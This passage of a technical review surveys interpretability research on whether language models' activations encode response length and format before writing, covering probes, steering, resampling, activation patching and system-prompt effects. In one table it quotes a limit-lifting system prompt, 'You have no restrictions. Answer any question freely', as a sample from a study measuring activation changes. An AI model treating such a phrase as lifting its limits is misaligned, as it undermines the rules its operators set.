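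Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, supply a text baseline for one model and one dataset. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned, and drew the responses by sampling. One probe reads the activations of the last prompt token, from all layers at once, and predicts the total length of the response. On Llama's answers to the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, the average errors were as follows:

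| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same length for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Prompt length | 52.4 |
| TF-IDF | 52.0 |
| Prompt length and TF-IDF | 50.5 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |

The text features account for half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess. To find the lowest average error any predictor could achieve from the prompt alone, the team sampled ten new responses to each prompt. Their lengths differed from the prompt's median length by an average of 30.0 tokens when the median included the response being measured, and 34.8 tokens when it didn't.

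By the paper's calculation, the probe closes 69% of the gap between the constant guess and the upper figure, and the text features close 34%. A format study would want to know what the probe adds to the text, which means using the text baseline as the floor:

$$U = \frac{50.5 - 42.3}{50.5 - 34.8} \approx 0.52$$

If the best possible error is 30.0, $U$ is 0.40, so the probe recovers roughly 40 to 52% of what the wording leaves unexplained. A stronger text classifier, such as a fine-tuned language model, would probably lower this share.

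The probe's error was lower than the constant guess's in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On the five natural-language datasets, it was between 57% and 88% of the constant guess's. In two further datasets, the model had to count up or down to a number given in the prompt, which fixed the response's length exactly. There the probe's error was between 4% and 51% of the constant guess's, but the training and test sets each contained one response for every number from 0 to 300, so the probe was tested on prompts it had trained on. Even so, it missed by 135 tokens on average when Mistral counted up, which shows that a probe can fail to recover information the prompt contains.

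A second probe predicted how many tokens were left at each point in the response. The team compared it with a simple countdown from the end-of-prompt estimate. On Llama's GSM8K answers, the countdown was off by 44.0 tokens and the second probe by 36.6. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with reasoning, the two methods were about equally accurate. The second probe was more accurate by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations, so the model's activations usually held better information about length during writing than at the end of the prompt.

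A model that catches a mistake should need more tokens, and the second probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens across 55 occurrences of "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's responses. The estimate barely changed at comparable points in other responses. The paper acknowledges that the probe may only have learned that "Wait" tends to come before long stretches of text.

The most useful result for format may be how these per-token probes transferred to new datasets. Probes trained on natural-language problems beat the new dataset's constant-guess baseline in 29 of 44 cases, while probes trained on the counting tasks did so in 2 of 28, both when moving from counting up to counting down. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that when a single feature of the prompt fixes the length, a probe can use anything that correlates with that feature, even something unrelated to length elsewhere. A prompt that says "use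 bullet points" fixes the format in a similar way. If the analogy holds, a probe trained on requested formats will often fail when the model chooses the format itself.

Merzouk and colleagues also tried to steer response length. They took the second probe's weights for layer 24 and added this direction to Llama's activations at every token. As they raised the strength from −8 to 8, the mean length rose from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. Steering worked less well at other layers. A strength of 4 sent 67% of responses to the 1,024-token limit at layer 16, but made responses shorter at layer 8. The team did not check whether random directions of the same size have a similar effect, or whether the steered answers were still correct. Since the direction came from a probe trained on tokens inside the response, the experiment doesn't test the signal at the end of the prompt.

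### Descriptions and outlines

A probe can only predict the labels it was given. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open questions about another model's activations. They put an instruction such as "Be a pirate" before an ordinary question and recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 15. They fed these activations into a copy of the model, the *decoder*, and trained it to answer questions such as how the assistant will speak. In some training examples they hid the instruction's activations, so the decoder had to rely on the information about it in later tokens' activations. The dataset had 16,732 examples.

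In one test, the decoder had to identify a hidden system prompt from the activations on the user's message. It beat GPT-4 by 10.8 percentage points, even though GPT-4 was given both the message and the model's reply. In the paper's example, the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be the mathematician Claude Shannon, and the user asks for a sentence containing "antidote". The reply mentions a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing just as well. When asked for the model's most famous discovery, the decoder outputs information theory. Its advantage is not very surprising, because the activations contain information from the system prompt, which GPT-4 was not given.

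The method's training data provides little evidence of how a model responds without added instructions. Pan and colleagues added instructions because most prompts lead to the model's default style. They also had OpenAI's o1-preview write the example responses, because Llama followed the instructions less faithfully. The decoder therefore learned what a response that follows the instructions would be like, which may differ from the one Llama would have produced.

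One could still train such a decoder on Llama's own uninstructed responses and ask it whether the answer will be a list. The right baseline would be the same decoder reading the prompt as text, because a decoder with eight billion parameters might recover the question from the activations and guess the format itself. Its success would then show little about Llama.

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover an outline of the whole response, with weak results. Llama-3.2-3B wrote many documents. A larger model condensed each one into up to five numbered points, and a text encoder turned this outline into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A linear map then predicted the vector from activations at the newline after the prompt, and the matching decoder turned the prediction back into text. GPT-4o-mini compared this text with the original outline.

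The decoded outlines matched the original's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal detail with it. For a document about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the decoded outline began with the discovery of small-scale dinosaurs and went on to experiments at the University of Leeds. Another, about student loans, repeated "Increased Expenditure" over and over. The prompts specified a title, a list of topics and an approximate length, so even a good match on subject would not show that the model had computed anything new.

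The same approach did better at paragraph breaks inside the response, where the target was only the next paragraph. Of the decoded paragraphs, 76% were at least from a related field, compared with 51% when Llama continued from the first ten tokens of the real paragraph with no other context. The next paragraph seems easier to recover than an outline of the whole document, although the encoder may also handle paragraphs better than outlines.

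None of this is evidence for or against the model committing to a format early, because every outline consisted of numbered points, whether the document itself was a list or an essay. The linear map's training targets therefore did not preserve the document's format.

### Does a short planning horizon rule out early format?

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that models plan only a short way ahead. They trained probes on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, using 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the same tasks. The probes start at the first tokens of the reasoning, just after the end of the prompt.

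One task asks whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. With the specially trained model, the probe did no better than chance (0.5) at the start of the reasoning. It gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 just before the model counted the last digit and 0.97 just after. Probes for upcoming tokens had the correct token in their top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, but did worse further ahead on most tasks.

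These findings don't carry over easily to format. Whether a count is odd or even depends on every digit, so the model can't compute the answer until it has done the counting. Choosing a format doesn't take this kind of work. For example, "How do I descale a kettle?" suits numbered steps whatever the steps are. Xu and colleagues also found that probes could detect a rough signal of the answer early for easier tasks, such as commonsense questions. Choosing a format seems closer to those tasks than to counting, though this is only an argument by analogy.

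Their probes predicted the length of the reasoning poorly from early activations on most tasks. The two clear exceptions, both in the specially trained model, were the digit task and a task about sums of numbers. In both, longer inputs need longer reasoning, so the probe could succeed by detecting input length. In a third task, deciding whether two points in a network are connected, the length of the reasoning depends on the path between them, and the predictions were poor. These results are a more direct warning that some of the length signal Dong and colleagues report could have a similarly simple source.

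### From length to format

The length results make it more plausible that format can be read early. Length is a property of the whole response and the prompt usually doesn't state it, yet activations at the end of the prompt predict it better than word counts do, at least on GSM8K. So the architecture allows that kind of information to appear before the first word.

The length results don't show that format can also be decoded at the end of the prompt. Merzouk and colleagues used a system prompt that told the models to solve problems step by step, so most of the GSM8K responses probably had similar formats. The probe could distinguish short solutions from long ones without any information about whether the model would have chosen steps if it hadn't been told to. On chat requests such as those in UltraChat, however, a length probe may partly be detecting format if the model's lists tend to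 be longer than its prose.

A simple calculation shows how well length alone could predict format. Suppose that half of a model's responses are lists averaging 300 tokens and half are prose averaging 200, with lengths normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 100 tokens. Someone who knew the exact length of every response could guess "list" for those above 250 tokens and "prose" for the rest, and would be right 69% of the time, the best possible from length alone. If they had only an estimate of length, with a standard deviation of error of 80 tokens, their accuracy would fall to 65%. A format probe that scored 68% on such data might therefore have learned only length, but one that scored 90% must be using other information. Real lengths are more skewed than this, but researchers can make the same calculation from the responses in their own study.

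Format might also be easier to predict than length, because it can depend on one early choice. Every sentence adds to the length, so small differences between samples accumulate. But a model that opens with a sentence of prose doesn't need to choose a list until that sentence ends. We can't determine from length probes which of these matters more.

### Which formats leave room for a probe?

Since nobody has measured free choices directly, the comparison that follows is reasoning about how chat models usually behave. It ranks formats by how much a text baseline is likely to leave for a probe to add. For each format, one can imagine a prompt whose wording nearly gives it away and another on a similar topic that leaves it open:

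| Format | The wording nearly gives it away | The wording leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Code block | "Reverse a string in Python" | "Why are Python strings immutable?" |
| Table | "Compare these three phones on price, weight and battery life" | "Which of these three phones suits a teenager?" |
| Numbered steps | "How do I change a bicycle tyre?" | "What should I do about a slow puncture?" |
| Headed sections | "Write a report on the history of the bicycle" | "How did the bicycle change cities?" |
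| Bulleted list | "What are the advantages of cycling to work?" | "Is cycling to work a good idea?" |

Code blocks are probably the easiest format to predict and the least informative. Words in the prompt such as "Python", "function" and "error" should let a text classifier predict them almost perfectly, so a probe could hardly do better. Conceptual questions about programming are more informative, because a model may or may not include a short example. A study of code blocks would do best to use only those questions, even though this means discarding most of the data.

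Tables are also easy to predict when the user names both the things to compare and the points of comparison. Otherwise they are likely to be rare, which can make balanced accuracy misleading. Suppose that 3% of responses contain a table, and that a probe detects 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, but only 36% of the responses it flags contain a table. A useful test would include only comparison questions, where the model might reasonably choose a table, bullets or prose.

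"How do I" is a strong cue for numbered steps, so a text baseline should do well here too. Short procedures can more easily be written as either steps or prose, because three actions fit comfortably into one sentence. The model may already have some information about the number of actions before it starts writing, so a probe for numbered steps could succeed just by detecting how long the procedure is.

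Models mostly use headings in long answers, and the results so far suggest that length can be at least partly decoded at the end of the prompt. A probe that only estimated length would correctly predict many uses of headings, so comparing answers of similar length matters even more for headings than for lists.

Headings also tend to come first. In an example from *One Token Away from Collapse*, Llama begins its explanation of gradient descent, a method for training models, with a bold title. When a response starts this way, a probe at the end of the prompt may only be reading the next token.

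The choice between bullets and prose is probably the best test. Advice, reasons and opinions can take either form with the same content, and both versions can begin with the same sentence. The prompt's wording should predict the form less well here than it does for code. But as with free choices generally, it is hard to find enough prompts on which the model strongly favors one form.

Bulleted and numbered lists may be even harder to tell apart. When the order of the items doesn't matter, little in the question favours a hyphen over "1.", unless the user asks for something like "five tips". The model may not choose between them until it reaches the first marker. If a probe can separate lists from prose at the end of the prompt but can't separate bulleted from numbered lists, that would suggest that the activations encode "list" before they encode which kind.

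## At which layers and tokens does the commitment form?

A chat model runs each token through all its layers before it starts on the next one, so researchers can locate a choice of format in two ways. They can hold the token fixed, usually at the end of the prompt, and look for the layer at which a probe begins to recover the format. They can also ignore the layers and look for the point in the response after which the format no longer changes. These methods can give different results. For example, a model might favour a list by layer 15 of the last prompt token and still write prose because of how its first sentence happened to begin.

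### Resampling from inside a response

Researchers can find the token where the commitment forms using only the model's outputs. They cut a response after its first $t$ tokens, sample many continuations from there, and count how often each format appears. The share of lists estimates $p(\text{list} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$. As $t$ increases, this probability moves from its value at the end of the prompt to 0 or 1 when the response is complete.

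Take an invented question to which the model responds with a list 70% of the time, and suppose it has only two ways to begin:

| Opening | Probability of the opening | p(list) after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here are" | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| "The" | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.70 |

The average is still 0.70 after the opening, and it has to be, because

$$p(\text{list} \mid x) = \sum_w p(w \mid x)\; p(\text{list} \mid x, w)$$

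where $w$ runs over the possible openings. The same is true at every later token. A plot that averages over many responses is therefore flat at 0.70, however sharply the individual curves rise and fall, so the individual curves are the ones to look at.

At the end of the prompt, the best guess is "list", which is right 70% of the time. After the opening, the best guess is "list" if the opening is "Here are" and "prose" if it is "The". These guesses are right $0.65 \times 0.97 + 0.35 \times 0.80 = 91\%$ of the time, so the opening resolves most of the uncertainty left by the prompt. Software draws the opening at random after the last layer has finished, so no probe at the end of the prompt can recover the result of the draw, at any layer. At most, it can recover the 70% probability of a list.

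The prompt already made "Here are" nearly twice as likely as "The". That may be because the model had computed that the question suits a list, or because "Here are" is a common opening that lists tend to follow. Resampling gives the same numbers in both cases, so it doesn't show that the model chooses a format by choosing its first words.

Pasting an opening into a model's response shows how those words affect the format, because the model's activations depend on the tokens and not on who chose them. If a researcher pastes in "Here are", the probability of a list is 0.97, the same as when the model writes the phrase itself. On another question, the probability might be 0.97 after either of two openings, which would mean the prompt had already determined the format.

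### Forks in real responses

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions from each. The model first wrote one response per question. At every token of that response, the team took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers, then averaged over the alternatives, weighted by probability, as in the formula above.

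On one trivia question, the most likely answer was the actress Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the response named Mia Sara at token 34. The continuations then switched to Sara almost immediately. In a maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and none on a coin-flip puzzle. It found at least one in only 7% of short stories that had to end in one of two given ways.

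Bigelow and colleagues take the unexpected forks as a hint that models decide what to say as they write. That may be right for GPT-3.5 on these tasks, but the team had no access to its activations, and the outcome could swing suddenly even if the model had done a good deal of computation beforehand.

The study did not include format among its outcomes, but forks between formats are plausible. For example, the two kettle answers diverge where one has "Here" and the other has "Half". If both words are likely at that point, the fork comes eleven words before the "1." that starts the list.

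To measure format, the method would need to use each format's plain share of the sampled continuations. The printed formula also weights each continuation by its own probability, although likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. The extra weight favours short continuations, because each further token lowers the probability, and this would skew the results if lists and prose differ in length. Thirty samples are also too few to detect small changes. At a true share of 0.70, the 95% margin of error is about 0.16 either way, so a rise to 0.97 would be detectable but a rise to 0.75 would not.

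This analysis can take far fewer tokens than the original, which used about a million per response. If the first list marker arrives at token 30, nothing after it can change whether the response contains a list. Cutting the response at 30 points and sampling 30 continuations of 200 tokens from each takes 180,000 tokens. Prose responses take more, because a list could still begin in any later paragraph.

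### Commitment before the answer is worded

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid sampling altogether. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct sums with a yes-or-no verdict at the end, such as whether $a+b+c+d$ is even, and had it fill in a template with the working first. At each token before the verdict, they computed how probable each verdict would be if it came next:

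$$\delta_t = \log p(\text{yes} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) - \log p(\text{no} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

Here "yes" and "no" stand for fixed phrasings such as "Verdict: yes". *Answer onset* is the first token at which a parser can identify the model's verdict. *Commitment time* is the earliest token before onset at which $\delta_t$ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 (a probability of 0.88) and after which it never favours the other verdict. The *lead* is the number of tokens between commitment time and answer onset.

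The team also repeated the experiment with stricter templates:

| Task | Mean onset | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, reworded | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| The same, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is $a+b$ greater than $c+d$? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The definition only allows commitment times before onset, so the leads are always positive and only their length is a finding. For the parity tasks, that length is less impressive than it looks, because the template has the model write "even or odd" on the line before the verdict. The model has therefore already given the answer in other words before the parser counts it. That word comes only about four tokens before the verdict, a gap close to the leads with the stricter templates. Zhang and colleagues warn that the length of the lead depends on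 the template.

They also tried stopping at the first strong preference instead of looking back from the end. On the parity tasks, this rule stopped at almost the first token, before the model had added anything up, and picked the eventual verdict 51 to 52% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would. On the comparison task, it also stopped almost immediately but picked the eventual verdict 95% of the time. This is probably because one can often see which of two sums is larger without working them out, whereas parity, like the digit counts in Xu and colleagues' study, takes the full calculation.

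The parity result also looks like a case of high commitment without a stored decision. Qwen answered every parity problem correctly, so resampling from the first token would presumably have given the same verdict nearly every time. By that measure, the prompt had already determined the outcome. But if Qwen had answered immediately, its verdict would have been no better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues point out that resampling needs random draws, because greedy decoding restarted partway through a greedy response reproduces the same ending. Their own measure needs no draws, but it is hard to apply to format. "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no" are short and differ in one word, but no such pair exists for lists and prose. At the end of the kettle prompt, "1." is very unlikely to come next, even if a list is almost certain to follow after two sentences. Prose has no marker to score and no onset,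 since a response can be identified as plain prose only once it ends. Scoring two complete answers instead would penalise whichever is longer. With more than two formats, one must also decide whether commitment means that one format stays the most probable, that it leads by some margin, or that the whole distribution is concentrated. Zhang and colleagues leave this case to later work.

### Cutting the reasoning short

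Models that reason before they answer could also settle the format during the reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off the reasoning after each sentence, closed the reasoning section, added the start of an answer and recorded the model's answer. This produced a sequence of forced answers for each question, starting with one given without any reasoning.

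The answer changed in 32% of queries to Qwen3-4B, according to the paper's summary. When it did change, the model went on to write an average of 760 more tokens of reasoning after the last change. The 32% hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Answer changed at least once | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2% | 1% |
| Multiple choice | 41% | 33% |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 37% |
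| Numeric answer | 81% | 77% |

With smoothing, a change counts only if the new answer lasts for several sentences. Smoothing matters most for numeric answers, where the average number of changes falls from 7.2 to 1.6.

The title claims more than the method can show. An answer may never change because the question is easy and the model would get it right even without reasoning. Forced answers show what the model would answer if it had to stop now, but not whether the remaining reasoning is a check that could have changed the answer or an explanation after the fact.

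This method carries over to format more easily. Researchers would cut the reasoning in the same places, close the reasoning section and let the model write its whole visible answer, several times at each cut. They would have to drop the prefix, because a phrase like "The answer is" pushes the model towards prose. This would estimate the probability of a list given the prompt and the reasoning so far. Picking a format resembles picking a tool, since the model chooses among a few familiar options depending on the kind of request. If the resemblance holds, the format would rarely change during reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short could itself affect the format, because a model stopped after two sentences might write a shorter answer than usual, with fewer lists and headings.

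Datta and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict, at the end of each sentence, whether the current forced answer would match the final one. Stopping when the probe was confident saved about 500 tokens per query with less than a 2% drop in accuracy. They compared this with stopping at random, but stopping after a fixed number of sentences might have come closer to the probe's performance.

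### Where length becomes readable

Probing at a fixed token can show how many layers the model needs before a probe succeeds. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a method for training models to hit a requested word count, and they also probe for the length of the finished response. Using 100 prompts, they probed the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the first and last tokens it generated.

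Length was readable from layer 2 at the last token, but at the first token it was almost unreadable in the early layers and became readable quite suddenly around layer 10. This pattern appeared before and after length training. The team concludes that planning a length takes deep processing, while counting words already written is a basic feature of the early layers.

However, the prompts specified a length between 128 and 512 words. A probe at the first token may have detected that number, and layer 10 may be where the number arrives from the prompt rather than where the model forms a plan. A hundred prompts is also a small sample for vectors with several thousand dimensions, although the team used cross-validation.

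The same property can take ten layers to become readable at one token but only two at the end of a response, because there the model only has to register how much text there is. Format should behave similarly. Once a response contains "1." at the start of a line, "list" will be easy to read in the first few layers, so a probe's success there is not evidence of planning.

### Readable in one place, used in another

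In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used rhyming couplets to study where a plan is readable and where it affects the output. Given a line that ends in "fright" and then a line break, a model should write a second line that ends in a word like "night". The line break is a close analogue of the end of the prompt, because the constraint is in the text before it and the word that satisfies the constraint comes on average eight tokens later.

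Probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better than probes at the tokens that followed. The gap between the line break and the first generated token grew with model size in the Gemma-3 family, from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also had a clear gap.

Ma and Rui then used *activation patching*. They ran the model on a line ending in "fear", saved the activation at one token and layer, and substituted it for the corresponding activation while the model continued the "fright" line. If the second line now rhymed with "fear", the model was using the information stored at that token and layer.

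In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and had its largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of the new lines rhymed with the substituted word (95% interval 48 to 78%). Patching the rhyme word beyond layer 30 is too late because the model has already copied the rhyme to the line break and reads it from there. Ma and Rui traced most of the copying to five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in layers 28 and 30.

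None of the other 13 models did this. When Ma and Rui patched every layer of the line break at once, between 0 and 7% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 67% for Gemma-3-27B. These models attended back to the rhyme word itself while writing the second line, even where a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that the rhyme may be readable there only because the model attends to the rhyme word from the line break, without any later step using that information.

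The patching covered only five pairs of prompts, and a rhyme, unlike a format, depends on a single earlier word. But the same thing could easily happen with format. The template's last line break might contain a readable "list" signal that doesn't affect the response, while the model attends to "How do I" each time it starts a new sentence.

### Comparing the depths

Studies report depth in different models and for different properties, so it helps to express each layer as a share of the total:

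| Study | Model | Measurement | Token | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Length becomes readable | Last of the response | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Zhang, Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Length becomes readable | First of the response | 10 of 28 | 36% |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Patching the rhyme works best | Line break | 33 of 62 | 53% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Verdict preference most readable | All before the verdict | 20–22 of 36 | 56–61% |
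| Di Cicco | Qwen3-4B | Code correctness, layer chosen most often | End of the prompt | 30 of 36 | 83% |

Dong and colleagues' mid-layer peak for length would fall near the middle of the table. Averaging these figures into a "planning depth" would be a mistake, because some rows give the layer where a signal first appears, others give the layer where a probe does best, and Ma and Rui's gives the layer where an intervention has the largest effect. Even on versions of the same model, Qwen3-4B, a probe for a verdict and a probe for code correctness peak about nine layers apart. A format study has no good reason to use any of these figures to choose its layer in advance.

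### Why the best layer may not be where the model makes the choice

Anything a probe finds at the template's final line break came from earlier tokens, and it may arrive there many layers after the layer that computed it. Suppose that by layer 12, at the question mark after "kettle", the model has computed that the question suits numbered steps. An attention head in layer 18 then copies this to the final line break, and later layers strengthen it until layer 22. A researcher who probes only the line break will see the signal appear at layer 18 and peak at layer 22, and will miss that it was already present at the question mark by layer 12.

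Even at the right token, a probe's accuracy can peak at a later layer than the one where the commitment forms. Information usually stays readable in the residual stream after the layer that computed it, and later layers can make it easier for a linear probe to extract. It may also have been present earlier in a form that a linear probe can't use. In the last layers, which prepare the next token, a signal about the rest of the response may fade even if the model has already used it.

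The fitting procedure can also shift the peak. Activations tend to grow with depth, so the same penalty on large weights restricts a probe more in early layers than in late ones. Rescaling the activations at each layer removes most of this effect. The peak is often nearly flat. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' sweep, the correlation was 0.886 at layer 20 and 0.902 at layer 22, a difference too small to mean much.

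Being able to read the outcome reliably from a layer doesn't show that the layer controls it, either. When the same team pushed activations at layer 24 along the direction their probe had found, $\delta$ moved by 0.12 on average at the highest strength, compared with a typical margin of 2.6, and none of the generated verdicts changed.

To locate a format choice properly, researchers would have to probe every layer at many tokens, from the user's last words through the chat template to the first formatting marker. They could label each token by resampling the response from that point and measuring how often a list follows, then train the probes to predict that probability. From the first generated token onwards, the text baseline should also receive the response so far. Otherwise, a probe that only detects "Here are" will appear to have found the point where the model chose a list.

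## How does a system prompt change the commitment?

The same question can get a list in one product and prose in another because developers write different system prompts. Some system prompts specify a format, such as bullet points, and others forbid one. *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, has a sarcastic persona that must write flowing prose and never use numbered lists. A system prompt can also make a format more or less likely without mentioning it. In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (2025), a voice assistant's system prompt calls for concise answers that are "easy to understand when spoken aloud". It rules out equations and hard-to-pronounce symbols but doesn't mention lists or headings.

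An explicit instruction can determine the format almost completely. In *The Last Fingerprint*, an instruction to write prose removed all headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists from the responses of eleven models, and nearly all from those of a twelfth. Commitment to prose is then close to 1 on every question, which leaves almost no variation for a probe to predict. If researchers mix system prompts that require lists with others that forbid them, the format varies again, but a probe can predict it just by recognising the system prompt.

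A voice prompt leaves more room. Suppose, as a simple model, that a system prompt $s$ shifts the log-odds of a list by the same amount $b_s$ on every question $x$:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{list} \mid s, x)}{1 - p(\text{list} \mid s, x)} = a_x + b_s$$

Here $a_x$ is the log-odds without the system prompt. The same system prompt can weaken commitment on one question and strengthen it on another. Suppose that, without the system prompt, the model uses lists 95% of the time on the kettle question and 55% of the time on the limescale question. If $b_s$ is −2, these rates fall to 72% and 14%. Commitment drops from 0.95 to 0.72 on the kettle question but rises from 0.55 to 0.86 on the limescale question, because the model now usually answers that one in prose.

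Researchers have probed models under system prompts that name or rule out a format. Nobody appears to have probed for format under system prompts that only make a format more or less likely, though there is some work on how personas change activations.

### How widely the activations change

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, gave 20 short system prompts to 17 instruction-tuned models, each with the same 100 questions. At every layer they compared the activations with and without the system prompt, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and uniform rescaling. They counted a layer as changed if the score fell below 0.95. These are the averages for the 14 smaller models:

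| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Subject | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

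Some of the personas also dictate form, such as a Python programmer who must write only code and an actor who must answer in iambic pentameter. But the grumpy old man persona has no such instruction and still changed 47.8% of layers, about as many as the explicit format instructions did. A persona can therefore affect much of the model's processing without dictating form, although this result doesn't show whether it makes lists more or less likely.

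Usama and Chang also trained a probe to identify the type of system prompt from the change in activations. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer. The probe classifies the prompt, not the response, and a text classifier could presumably do the same. There were only 19 non-empty system prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise each one unless the training and test sets used different prompts.

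One of their experiments measured something like format by counting how many lines of the output looked like code. On ten coding requests, they replaced the activations in the five layers that the system prompt changed most with activations from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the count more than doing the same to the five least-changed layers. The method partly guarantees this result, because replacing an activation with a nearly identical one can't do much.

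### When the system prompt and the user disagree

The most detailed evidence on system prompts and format comes from the conflicts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues set up. They wrote 41 pairs of instructions and a program to check which one each response followed. Five pairs concern format or something close to it:

- a bulleted list or a numbered list
- numbered sections or flowing prose
- bullets with sub-bullets or paragraphs
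- JSON or plain English
- JSON or Markdown with headings, bold text or bullets

The rest cover such things as tense, capital letters and emojis. The team tested every pair in four conditions:

| Condition | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| A | One instruction | The task |
| B | None | One instruction and the task |
| C | One instruction | The opposing instruction and the task |
| D | No instruction | Both instructions and the task |

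Each conflict was tested in both directions, so the system prompt asked for bullets in half of the trials and numbers in the other half. With 50 tasks and several wordings of each demand, there were 114,800 prompts per model.

When there was no conflict, all eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time. In condition C, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. To isolate the effect of putting an instruction in the system prompt, the team subtracted the rate at which the model followed the same instruction in condition D, where both came from the user:

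| Model | Effect of using the system prompt | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | Favours the system prompt |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Favours the system prompt |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | Favours the system prompt |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | Little effect |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | Little effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | Favours the user |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | Favours the user |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | Favours the user |

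Gemma-3-27B's chat template explains its result. The template has no system turn and puts the system prompt's text into the user's turn, so the model receives much the same input in conditions C and D.

A request for bullets in Llama-3.1-8B's system prompt thus makes bullets almost certain when the user has no preference, but has little effect when the user asks for a numbered list. This is another reason to measure commitment for the whole prompt rather than assign the system prompt a fixed strength.

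### Predicting which instruction wins

The team then probed Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt, using only conflicts in which the response clearly followed one side and balancing the two outcomes. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the baseline described earlier. When the team shuffled the labels, the probe's balanced accuracy fell to about 0.50.

That baseline is weaker than it looks. It is a logistic regression that adds separate effects for the pair of instructions, the wording of each, and their placement (which one was in the system prompt), so it can't capture how these interact. Suppose a model tends to write plain English rather than JSON, wherever each instruction is placed. It will then tend to follow the system prompt when the system prompt specifies plain English, but not when it specifies JSON. The effect of placement therefore depends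 on the pair, but the baseline has only one placement effect for all 41 pairs. A table with a separate rate for each of the 82 combinations of pair and placement would capture these tendencies, and might close much of the 17-point gap.

The replications give some support to this explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes did well when trained and tested at the same token, apparently even at the last token of the system prompt. The model hasn't read the user's message at that point, so the probe can only be using the system prompt's instruction. Probes trained at that token scored between 0.47 and 0.53 when tested at other tokens, no better than chance.

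Transfer between types of instruction was also poor. Probes trained and tested within one category had an average balanced accuracy of 0.68 on Qwen and 0.65 on gpt-oss. On other categories, the averages fell to 0.50 and 0.56. The much higher scores on the full dataset may therefore come largely from telling the conflicts apart, although smaller training sets could also have hurt the within-category probes.

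The best scores on these two models, 0.951 and 0.930, were 20 and 16 points above their baselines. Qwen's best probe read the last token of the response, after the model had already produced the format, and gpt-oss's read the first generated token, so neither score comes from the end of the prompt.

Even a perfect probe of this kind wouldn't predict format by itself, because it predicts *which instruction wins*:

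| System prompt asks for | User asks for | Winner | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | Numbers | System prompt | Bullets |
| Bullets | Numbers | User | Numbers |
| Numbers | Bullets | System prompt | Numbers |
| Numbers | Bullets | User | Bullets |

If the four rows are equally common, knowing whose request the model followed gives no information about whether bullets will appear unless we also know which format each party requested. Researchers could relabel the same responses by format and train a new probe, but that probe would still be distinguishing between two formats that the prompt names.

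### Three probes, three directions

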